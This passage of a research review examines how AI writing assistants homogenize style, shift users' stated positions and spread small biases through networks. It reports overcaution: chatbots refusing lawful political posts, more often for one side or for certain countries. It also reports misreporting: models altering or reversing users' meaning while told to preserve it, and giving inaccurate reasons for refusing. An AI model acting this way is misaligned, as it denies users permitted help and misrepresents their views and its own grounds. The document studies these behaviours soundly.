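| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, improve syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Eleven of the twelve results are reductions, and ten of those are statistically significant. The general finding is solid for these models, but the published range of "21% to 50% across datasets and models" makes it sound more consistent than it is, because it leaves out the two smallest reductions and the one increase. Measured in standard deviations, as the spread of opinions was earlier, the same range is a reduction of roughly 11% to 29%.

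The request about syntax and grammar also included "other revisions that are necessary", which allowed the models to do much more than correct mistakes. All three models are several generations old, and a current one might follow a narrower request more faithfully. Nobody edited the results, whereas a real writer could restore a favourite phrase. However, Röttger and colleagues found that writers left most AI paragraphs unchanged.

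Rewriting removed some of the information that style carries about the writer. The researchers trained programs to guess writers' traits from unedited texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. The programs' accuracy score fell by about six percentage points on average. When they guessed which of four age groups a member of the US Congress belonged to, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from chance. A writer who wants to avoid age discrimination may welcome this loss, but a psychologist who looks for signs of depression in someone's language may not.

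The claim that AI "erased" particular links between words and personality is weaker. Extraverts used slightly more pronouns in the original texts, with a correlation of 0.064. The researchers count this link as lost after rewriting because it was no longer statistically significant, but the correlation had only fallen to 0.055.

### A small effect, pooled over 19 studies

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment that is an early example of the worry about sameness. Its title states that generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content". Both effects can happen at once. Suppose ten people write stories and an assistant suggests the same good twist to five of them. Each of those five stories improves, but someone who reads all ten meets the same twist five times. Change.org's petitions followed a similar pattern, as individual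 texts were rated better but varied less from one another.

Many experiments have since tested the idea, with mixed results. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small homogenization effect. Several results often came from the same experiment, so the researchers did not count related results as independent evidence. The effect held up under different analyses, and journals' tendency to publish only positive results did not explain it.

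Researchers conventionally call an effect small when it is around a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a random pair of AI-assisted texts would be more alike than a random pair of unassisted ones about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Nobody would notice this from reading a handful of texts, but an editor or a teacher who reads a large collection might start to feel that everything sounds the same.

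The effect was larger in tasks that restricted the topic than in largely open-ended ones. This may be because a narrow question has fewer good answers, and a model tends to offer everyone the same few. Political questions are often narrow in this way, so the effect on opinion writing might be relatively large. But the pooled studies are about creative work, where people seldom have a prior view to defend, and someone with a firm opinion has more reason to reject the model's standard answer.

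Some scholars argue that groups benefit when their members think differently. If so, even a small average loss of variety could do harm. However, the meta-analysis measures the variety of what people produced with AI and does not show how much their thinking had changed.

### Pizza, Christmas and American spelling

Two groups' writing can become more alike because each moves towards the other or because one adopts the other's habits. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether autocomplete makes Indians write more like Americans. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived their whole lives in one country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks'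 leave. The researchers randomly chose who got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

The model most often suggested pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, although the researchers had not told it to favour any culture. Indian participants took 53% of their text from suggestions, compared with 42% among Americans. Both groups finished about a third faster than people without the tool.

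Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they received AI suggestions. Their writing showed more of a preference for Western foods, for example, and some described their own dishes and festivals in less detail and more as an outsider would. This change in description is easier to overlook than a change in content because the essay is still about an Indian festival.

Agarwal and colleagues had considered instructing the model to make American suggestions, but found in a trial that it already did so by default. It switched to Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian. A writer who had typed "Diwali" would get relevant help, but one who had typed only "My favourite festival is" would be offered Christmas. As with the essays on money and happiness, the model used its default when the writer had not specified something.

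The experiment is small, with 24 Indian participants in the group without AI, and the texts could be as short as 50 words. People in India who work on an international survey site may also know American culture better than most Indians do, which could make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Some of the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results. For example, to compare how alike the Indian and American texts were without AI, the researchers treated 2,728 pairs of texts as independent observations, although only 53 people had written the texts.

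Published petitions on Change.org show a similar pattern. When the site introduced its AI writing tool, the share of petitions with recognizably American spelling or vocabulary rose in Canada, Great Britain and Australia, while the recognizably British share stayed about the same. Most earlier petitions had contained no word that identified either variety, and longer petitions are more likely to include one, such as "organize". Greater length therefore explains some of the increase, but not why the extra words were so often American. Spelling matters much less than a festival, but the change shows that people publish a model's default even when it differs from what they were taught at school.

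### One assistant or two

If everyone consults the same assistant, adding a second one might restore some variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested this with people who had about five minutes to write an argumentative essay and another five to write a creative one. Some had no AI, some had one general assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some had both models at once in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants gave at most 50 words of feedback at a time and were meant to offer suggestions rather than finished text.

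To compare ideas rather than wording, the researchers had another model extract three to five key points from each essay, then measured how similar the points were across writers. This makes the study more relevant to opinion than a comparison of whole texts would be.

| Condition | Average similarity of ideas | Quality compared with no AI (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
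| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

One assistant made ideas significantly more alike than no AI did (p = 0.033), although the difference was only 0.013. With two assistants, similarity was almost the same as without AI. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065), so the second assistant may not have helped, although the paper's abstract says that the pair preserved more diversity. The result is promising but needs to be repeated with more people, especially because only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays.

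The experiment also changed both the number of assistants and their roles, since the two assistants were specialized. A single assistant told to raise counterarguments might have done as well. Adding a group with two general assistants and another with one specialized assistant would show which change matters.

People with two assistants also reported feeling overwhelmed or confused more often, and one found it distracting when suggestions arrived from one model and then the other. A remedy that makes writing harder may not last outside an experiment, where people can stop using the second assistant. Consulting two companies' models also won't add much if they have the same defaults. In that case, both would probably have suggested Christmas to the Indian writers.

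### Does rewriting preserve what people meant?

Two of these research groups seem to disagree about whether AI rewriting preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues write that it retains a text's core content, and the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats that styles converge "without changing the overall meaning". Abdulhai and colleagues, who had models re-edit 86 student essays, conclude that AI consistently alters the writer's intended meaning.

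Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its own rewritten version and found that 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at the direction in which the texts moved and found that they mostly moved the same way. Both can be true of the same texts, because a small change can make texts more alike if it is the same change each time. Suppose two texts have toy embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a similarity of 0. A model adds the same small element to each, giving (1, 0, 0.3) and (0, 1, 0.3). Each new text has a similarity of 0.96 to its original, so its content has survived by the first measure. But the similarity between the two texts has risen from 0 to 0.08, which is more than the whole increase on Change.org.

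The evidence that content survives is also weaker than it looks from the figure of 87%. A similarity score of 0.95 means little without a baseline, because some embedding models give even unrelated texts scores above 0.9. Four of Sourati and colleagues also compared 20 original stories with their rewritten versions and rated their similarity at 2.97 out of 3 on average. That is reassuring about the plots of short stories, but it doesn't show whether rewriting weakens a thesis. One of their examples, a story about a prisoner tied to a chair, doesn't have one.

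Arguments are more sensitive to small edits. Deleting "perhaps" or moving a "not" can change what the writer is claiming while barely changing the text's embedding. The re-edited student essays include clear examples of this, but without a count they show only that rewriting can alter a conclusion, not that it usually does.

Rewriting can affect at least three parts of a text's content: its subject, the side it takes, and how strongly it takes that side. The subject nearly always survives. The side usually seems to survive too, but nobody has properly measured how often it changes. The strength of the position is the least likely to survive. The best evidence for this is the blind ratings that Röttger and colleagues collected, in which readers found the writers more extreme in the AI versions. Researchers could measure how often the side changes by asking readers which side each of a thousand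 ordinary arguments takes, before and after rewriting, and counting the reversals.

A change in style can also be mistaken for a change in position. After the models rewrote speeches by members of Congress, the programs that predicted authors' traits labelled more of the speakers as Democrats, including many who were Republicans. The programs had learned from vocabulary, not from what a speech argued for, so this could equally mean that the models had softened Republican positions or that they had replaced phrases Republicans favour and left every policy in place.

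The same caution applies to all the similarity scores. An AI tool could take two petitions about a bicycle lane, one demanding it and one opposing it, expand both to 200 words, raise their reading level, and have each call on the council to implement a plan that serves the whole community. The petitions would then look much more alike, but the petitioners would disagree as much as before.

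## Audits of what models change and refuse, and how small biases could spread

Most of the experiments so far needed human writers, which limits how many models and topics they can cover. In an audit, researchers instead send many texts or requests directly to a model and examine its responses. This can show which way an ordinary model shifts a text when nobody has told it to take a side, but not what people would then publish.

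### How the largest audit scored stance

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to turn single-sentence arguments into social media posts, on eight topics such as gun control, nuclear energy and the death penalty, and to improve existing tweets, on six topics such as feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. Abortion appeared in both sets, so there were 13 topics in all. Eight of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The requests were plain, such as "Improve the following post", and each came with an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. The researchers used three wordings for each task and collected five answers to each, which gave 15 new versions of every text.

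To score a text, the researchers compared its embedding with two reference points, the average embedding of human texts labelled "in favour" of the topic and the average of those labelled "against". If f and a are the text's cosine similarities to these two averages, its score is

1 / (1 + e^(−(f − a)/T))

The constant T sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into a confident score. With invented values of f = 0.62, a = 0.58 and T = 0.05, the score is 0.69. The researchers calculated scores with five embedding models and averaged them, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

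This method measures stance better than ordinary cosine similarity because the researchers instructed the embedding models to focus on stance and used labelled examples. It correctly identified the stance of 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the human arguments. Accuracy was lowest for tweets about feminism, at 82%.

The score measures how confident the software is about which side a text takes, not how strongly the text takes it. In one example, a tweet with a feminist hashtag said that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly", and it scored 0.70. The improved version, which is "proud to stand up" for equality, scored 0.97. The writer may have been just as committed as the new version sounds, only less direct. But if models only made opinions clearer, posts against a topic would move towards 0 as much as posts in favour moved towards 1. The researchers used equal numbers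 of each where they could, so these changes should roughly cancel, and a shift in the average needs another explanation.

### Which way the posts moved

The shifts did not cancel out. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved tweets, their average stance moved in favour of five of the six topics and against the sixth, atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns on both tasks, though the shift could have been due to chance for a few combinations of model and topic.

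These averages leave out every version that switched sides from the original, because a user would be unlikely to publish one. The researchers counted those reversals separately. The table gives the share of posts that the software classified as having changed sides, for one of the open models and for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | GPT-5.6: for → against | GPT-5.6: against → for |
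|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | <1% | 61% | <1% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | <1% | 15% |
| Gun control | <1% | 32% | <1% | 21% |
| Nuclear energy | <1% | 27% | 2% | 11% |
| Death penalty | 22% | <1% | 11% | 2% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

This is the closest thing so far to a count of how often rewriting changes a writer's side, but software produced it, not readers. Some tweets were really reversed. Llama 3.1 8B turned a tweet with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Another small model failed to detect the sarcasm in a tweet about melting ice and replaced a hashtag calling climate change a hoax with a call for climate action. Other changes are closer to softening. A tweet declaring that Jesus "wasn't real" became a remark that his story continues to inspire people, whether or not they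 believe in him, which drops the writer's claim without quite asserting the opposite. It is hard to believe that Gemma reversed three-fifths of the tweets against feminism, and the figure probably includes many that it only made polite.

The lopsidedness is harder to explain as scoring error than the totals are. Random errors would produce reversals in both directions, as they may have done for Trump, but posts about gun control almost never changed from support to opposition. Systematic error is still possible because the researchers tested the scoring software on human texts. If polished, upbeat prose resembles the human tweets in favour of feminism, the software could score a change of tone as a change of position.

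To check the scores, they added a line to Gemma's instructions saying which political views it supported, in seven versions from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The measured shifts changed to match. As the line became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. So the scores do respond to political content, but only human readers could confirm that a score change of zero means an unchanged opinion.

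Many of the shifts match liberal positions in the United States, such as support for gun control and opposition to the death penalty, but others don't. Gemma made tweets more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. A preference for positive wording could explain some of this, since a model asked to make a post "more engaging" may add enthusiasm, and enthusiasm about a person reads as support.

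The models' stated opinions only partly predicted these shifts. The researchers had each model write a statement about every topic, compared its stance with the model's effect on other people's posts, and found a moderate correlation of 0.41. Models that wrote favourably about atheism still moved posts against it. Most tests of political bias in AI examine a model's own answers, so a model could pass them and still tilt what its users write.

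GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent of the models, reversed far fewer tweets than Gemma did, though usually in the same direction. On gun control, it still changed about a fifth of the opposing arguments. Newer and larger models may follow the instruction to preserve meaning more closely, but one commercial model is not enough to establish a trend.

In the conference version of their paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the biases as easy to control through simple changes to a model's instructions. Their experiment partly supports this, because a single sentence was enough to move the shift up or down. But when Röttger and colleagues told a model not to exaggerate writers' views, most of the exaggeration remained. A platform would probably find it easier to make its editing tool favour one side than to make it favour neither.

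### One line in Grok's instructions

X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that asks the chatbot Grok for background on another user's post. The explanation can affect how readers understand the post, even though the text stays the same. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature.

The audit used 78 tweets about abortion that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, with at most one per account. Grok explained each tweet five times, using three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

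For pro-choice tweets, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, more than half supported the writer's side and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated claims about the same tweet, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life writers 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice writers (95% credible interval 9 to 38), and opposed pro-choice writers 4 points more often than pro-life writers (1 to 8).

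On its own, this gap could reflect differences in the tweets. For example, the pro-life tweets may have mentioned more events or studies that Grok could look up. The researchers largely addressed this problem by removing, one at a time, the four guidelines in X's instructions on what makes a good answer and running the same tweets again. Only one guideline affected the tilt. It asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) Including this line increased the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

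Since the tweets were the same each time, the guideline must have caused the increase, even though it doesn't mention abortion or either side of the debate. Grok seems to have treated pro-choice views as the mainstream narrative and challenged those. Most of the writing models tilted the other way, moving posts about abortion towards support. A platform's choice of words can therefore matter more than any leaning the models share.

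The audit covers one subject, uses tweets from 2016 or earlier, and did not have people check the full set of labels. It ran Grok 4.1 Fast through an API, so the button on X may behave differently, particularly if X has since changed the model or the instructions.

### How a bias could build up in a network

A shift of a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1 could add up, because people read each other's posts, adjust their views a little and post again, and each new post may pass through the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process, based on a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

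Each person has a starting view between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, they form a new view from two ingredients:

new view = λ × starting view + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' published views

The weight λ measures stubbornness. At 1, people ignore everyone else, and at 0 they keep no attachment to where they began. In the full model, some neighbours can count for more than others. The AI tool affects the second ingredient, because neighbours see what a person publishes and not what the person thinks:

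published view = m × held view + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the position the AI pulls every text towards, and m is the share of the writer's own view that remains. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, a writer whose view is at 0.2 appears to be at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.3 and that the population consists of two equal camps, one starting at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, so the average starting view is 0.4. Members of each camp read only their own side, so without AI neither camp would move. If the tool edited everyone's posts once, the first camp would appear at 0.30 and the second at 0.62. The average would then be 0.46, a one-off bias of 0.06.

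Now let people react to what they read. After one round, the first camp's view is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.27. Its members then write from 0.27, the tool lifts their posts to about 0.36, and the next round moves them further. The process slows down and settles when a round no longer changes anything. At that point a camp that started at s holds a view x for which

x = λs + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν)

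Collecting the terms in x gives

x = [λs + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − m(1 − λ)]

This is (0.06 + 0.098) / 0.44, or about 0.36, for the first camp and (0.18 + 0.098) / 0.44, or about 0.63, for the second.

| | First camp | Second camp | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one round | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| After two rounds | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
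| At equilibrium | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The average has moved by about 0.095, which is 1.59 times the one-off bias. The gap between the camps has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.27, although neither camp has read anything the other wrote. Drift and homogenization here affect both what people believe and what they publish. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour whom everyone listens to and who never changes their mind.

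The figure of 1.59 comes from adding up the rounds. The first round moves the average by 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. Each later round adds m(1 − λ) = 0.56 times as much as the one before, because 70% of any change passes to readers and the tool preserves 80% of it in the next post. The total is 0.042 / (1 − 0.56), and so the bias grows by a factor of

(1 − λ) / [1 − m(1 − λ)]

The researchers prove that this formula holds for the average whenever everyone is equally stubborn and has as much total influence on others as others have on them. With m at 0.8, the final shift exceeds the one-off bias only if λ is below about 0.44. At higher values of λ, people would be stubborn enough to dampen the bias.

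### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes everybody uses the tool. If a random half of each camp used it, posts would keep 90% of their authors' views on average instead of 80%, and the average would move by 0.057 instead of 0.095, about three-fifths as far.

It also assumes that there is only one AI. Suppose that half of each camp switched to a rival tool that pulled texts towards 0.1. The two pulls would average 0.4, so the population's average would stay where it started. But the gap between the camps would still shrink to 0.27, because its final size doesn't depend on ν. Competition between tools with opposite biases can therefore prevent drift without preventing homogenization. If each camp instead chose the tool that suited it, with the first camp using the rival, the camps would settle at about 0.17 and 0.63, further apart than they began. The audit suggests that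 current models mostly share their biases, so their pulls are unlikely to cancel out.

The assumption that m is below 1 matters even more. It means the AI pulls every text towards the same point, so some homogenization is built into the model. But readers in the UK experiment found writers more extreme when they used AI, which corresponds to an m above 1. If m is 1.1 and ν is 0.5, the tool pushes each post slightly further from the middle. The camps then settle at about 0.11 and 0.63, and the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.52. A small change in m therefore makes the model predict polarization instead of convergence.

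People's influence on each other is fixed too. Real users unfollow people, argue with them or begin to distrust posts that sound artificial. The researchers tried a version in which users became less stubborn as the posts they read moved further from their starting views, and used AI less as their own views grew stronger. Users still couldn't choose whom to read. The average view still moved in the AI's direction. Surprisingly, it moved further when people with strong views were quicker to give up the tool, which the researchers don't explain.

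Another simplification weakens the drift in the model. In the model, a person's own edited post doesn't affect what that person thinks, but the autocomplete experiments found that writing with a biased assistant does change people's views.

### Where the figure of 8.9 comes from

In real networks, a few accounts have many followers, and real models don't pull every text by the same proportion. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore also ran simulations on a map of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links, replacing the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. They gave users starting views that clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, let 60% of them use the tool and ran 100 rounds. They then compared the final average view with that of a network without AI.

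On abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, but this is the largest value among many combinations of settings, not a forecast. The shift was greatest when people were least stubborn and when starting views were almost evenly divided, with the AI favoring the slightly smaller side. Networks based on Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

Under the simple formula, the amplification can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, however weak the AI's pull. This limit is about 2.3 at λ = 0.3 and reaches 8.9 only when λ is about 0.1, meaning that people give nine times as much weight to what they read as to their original opinions. The limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, because their curves and networks are more complicated, but it suggests that the highest figures describe people with very little attachment to their original opinions.

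Probably few people are like that on abortion. Hardly anyone changed position in the live group discussions run by Huq and colleagues, though years of reading might have more effect than one short conversation. Strong amplification seems more likely on new issues, where people have no settled view yet. A large multiple of a very small bias can also still be small. If the tool shifts posts by 0.01, a factor of 8.9 makes the final shift 0.089.

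Earlier research has tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model against real-world data and experiments with people, but not in settings where people communicate through an AI. The simulations show that a small bias could add up across a network under plausible conditions. No one has measured whether this happens on any actual platform.

### Refusing to write one side

When a model refuses to write a post, the writer gets no text, whereas an edited post still appears. But a refusal is easier to notice than an edit, and the writer can then write the post alone or try another model.

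In February 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) tested how often this happened. They work for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for freedom of expression. They put 268 prompts to six chatbots, asking for the main arguments behind controversial but lawful opinions and for Facebook posts supporting and opposing them. One prompt asked for a case against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, and another for a case that white Protestants have too much power in the United States. In an interview for Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*, Mchangama also mentioned prompts for and against the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory.

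The chatbots refused over 40% of the prompts. They also often wrote for one side of a dispute but not the other, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. One-sided refusals matter more for public debate than the same number spread across both sides, because a chatbot that drafts posts for a policy's supporters but not its opponents makes it easier for only the supporters to speak.

These results are now old. The chatbots tested included ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and Claude running on Claude 2, according to the annexes to The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024). FIRE, a US free speech organization, reports a refusal rate of about 25% in a repeat of the test. In a larger test in August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models, or 512 in total, and the models refused about 17% of them. The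 table shows how many they accepted.

| Company | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | All prompts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Meta | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral AI | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Google | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Anthropic | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

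The models from all three companies tested in both 2024 and 2025 became more permissive. Anthropic's model refused every request for a Facebook post in 2024 and accepted 58% in 2025. The prompts changed between the tests, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but that change alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The Western models' remaining refusals all concerned Facebook posts. These models would summarize any argument in the test but were less willing to help a user make it in public. The two Chinese companies' models also refused to give arguments on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and Taiwan.

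The researchers sent each prompt only once, in English, and chose the topics themselves. They also counted a text as accepted if it did what the user had asked but added counterarguments, which might not have satisfied someone who wanted a persuasive post. The think tank invited all eight companies to comment on its assessments and published the replies in an appendix.

### Criticizing kings and presidents

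The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models would criticize some governments more readily than others. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, they named four targets, such as the head of government or the ruling party.

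In March 2026, researchers sent seven requests about each target to ten models, five times each. Technical failures reduced the 14,000 planned answers to 13,524. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. All were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where this criticism is legal. Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and in a separate check it matched human judgment 97% of the time.

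Models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because there were only ten places. It also varied greatly between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones.
- Llama 4 Maverick refused none about permissive places and 30% about restrictive ones.
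- Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

Llama's result shows that a low overall refusal rate can mislead, because a company can make a model much more open on the questions it tests and still leave large gaps on others. According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to under 2% in Llama 4.

Refusal rates showed no such difference for requests about violence or requests for opinions. But when models did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. Of 232 answers that advised against protest there, 57% mentioned risk in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about permissive places. Admiration for the government was seldom the reason given. A warning about risk is sensible for somebody in Bangkok but less relevant to somebody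 planning a demonstration in Brisbane, which is the Oversight Board's own example.

The models' stated reasons were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once saying that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. A user who believed such explanations might conclude that a lawful flyer was illegal or that no AI tool would write it. This could discourage people in much the same way as a posting prompt, but the audit involved no human users, so it did not measure how many would have written the flyer themselves.

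Restrictive laws may not be the cause of the refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other permissive places. Models may have learned to treat anything related to tensions over China as sensitive, or to avoid subjects that often appear alongside warnings about danger. The Board says it can't determine the cause, but suggests it could be training data, later adjustments by the companies, or both.

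A separate study in *Nature* offers evidence for the first of these. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese state-controlled media reaches the training data of AI models and can influence their answers, and that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In an example from *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), ChatGPT said that China is generally not considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had planted the material to influence AI. Because the Board tested only in English, it would have missed such differences.

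Tang also reports that the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the Board's findings and received no immediate replies. Companies have since released newer models, and the Board warns that its results may not apply to them. Refusals fell between 2024 and 2025, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But a model could refuse fewer requests overall and still refuse more requests about Thailand than about Britain, so only repeating the comparison with the newer models would show whether that gap remains.

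### Whether the law covers such bias

Tsirtsis and colleagues, including Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation, argue that a tool that biases its users' posts is problematic but legal in the European Union. Two laws come closest to covering such a tool.

The AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires companies that make general-purpose models to document how they tested them. It doesn't clearly require them to test whether a model moves opinions in one direction. Makers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that a biased edit would count as one. Stricter rules apply to systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election", but an "improve" button isn't intended for that, even if it has that effect. The Act also requires labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest,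 unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The researchers expect this duty will rarely apply to platforms.

The Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines, and its heaviest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users. These companies must investigate and reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on freedom of expression, civic debate and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether judges would count biased edits as a systemic risk, partly because a slanted sentence can be true. The law's wording seems broad enough to include them. The larger obstacle is probably the lack of evidence, since no study has shown that an editing tool changed opinion on a real platform. The law also requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, which could provide that evidence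 if the companies complied.

The US Federal Trade Commission proposed a related policy in July 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, describes its target as companies that "surreptitiously" train models to distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons, and calls this premise speculative. An accidental tilt in an edited post would not fit that description. The tilt in Grok's explanations might not either, because it came from a written instruction that X had published rather than from training.

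## When does steering expression reduce epistemic autonomy?

An edit can be legal and still be unfair to the writer, perhaps because it reduces their epistemic autonomy. Philosophers disagree about what epistemic autonomy requires, so the same writing tool can meet the requirements of one account but not those of another.

### Reasoning, endorsement and history

On the oldest account, autonomous people think for themselves. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant urged readers to use their own understanding and mocked those who relied on a book instead. In *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), Elizabeth Fricker described an extreme version in which a person takes nobody's word for anything. Fricker doesn't recommend it, because a human who lived this way would know very little. A more moderate version requires only that people weigh the reasons themselves, wherever those reasons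 came from.

Other philosophers care less about how a person reached a belief than about whether the person would stand by it. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed this idea for desires. In their view, a smoker who wishes the craving would go away is less autonomous than one who is happy to have it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applies a similar test to beliefs, allowing people to take a belief from someone else if it would survive their own conscientious reflection. But whatever changed the belief may also have changed how the person reflects on it.

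J. Adam Carter's *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) makes autonomy depend on a belief's history, so two people could hold the same belief with the same confidence and only one hold it autonomously. Carter starts from a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, in which a surgeon secretly implants a device that reliably gives a man accurate beliefs about the temperature. The man may see no reason to reject these beliefs, but they bypassed his own abilities. Carter argues that such beliefs are not autonomous and so don't count as knowledge. The account adapts Alfred Mele's work on autonomous agency, which concerns attitudes that bypass a person's control and that the person can't easily shed.

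On John Christman's view, which combines history with endorsement, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to the process. For writing tools, the test is whether writers would object if they learned how their text or opinion came about.

### Relying on other people

People take their date of birth on someone's word, along with most of history, geography and medicine. If relying on testimony ruled out autonomy, hardly anyone would have autonomous beliefs about anything beyond their own experience. Fricker argues that it is rational to defer to someone better placed to know, provided there are good grounds for thinking so. The listener then uses their own reasoning to decide whom to trust.

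Relying on an editor usually threatens epistemic autonomy even less, because an editor changes only how a writer expresses a belief. The writer knows what the editor is for, can see the changes marked on the page and can ask about them. A writer who accepts nearly all the changes has still decided what the book argues.

An AI assistant could do an editor's job, but the conditions that make an editor harmless don't always hold. A chatbot that rewrites a paragraph usually returns the new version without marking the changes, so the writer has to compare the two versions to find them. The writer's trust also has to depend on how trustworthy the helper is, but most people who used the biased autocomplete thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

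### Can a nudge respect reasoning?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) is the best-known defence of steering people without forcing them. In one of its main examples, a cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what people eat, so the manager can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the manager may as well choose an order that is good for the customers, as long as anyone who wants other food can still easily take it. They add a publicity principle, borrowed from John Rawls, that a government should not use a nudge it would be unwilling to defend in public.

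This argument justifies some features of writing tools better than others. Some influence is unavoidable, because a messaging app that offers three replies has to put one of them first, and a model has to have some default tone. But an email program doesn't have to suggest sentences, and a developer doesn't have to add a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Writers also remain only partly free to choose. They can ignore every suggestion, but in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, suggestions interrupted people before they had worked out what to say, and ignoring them took effort.

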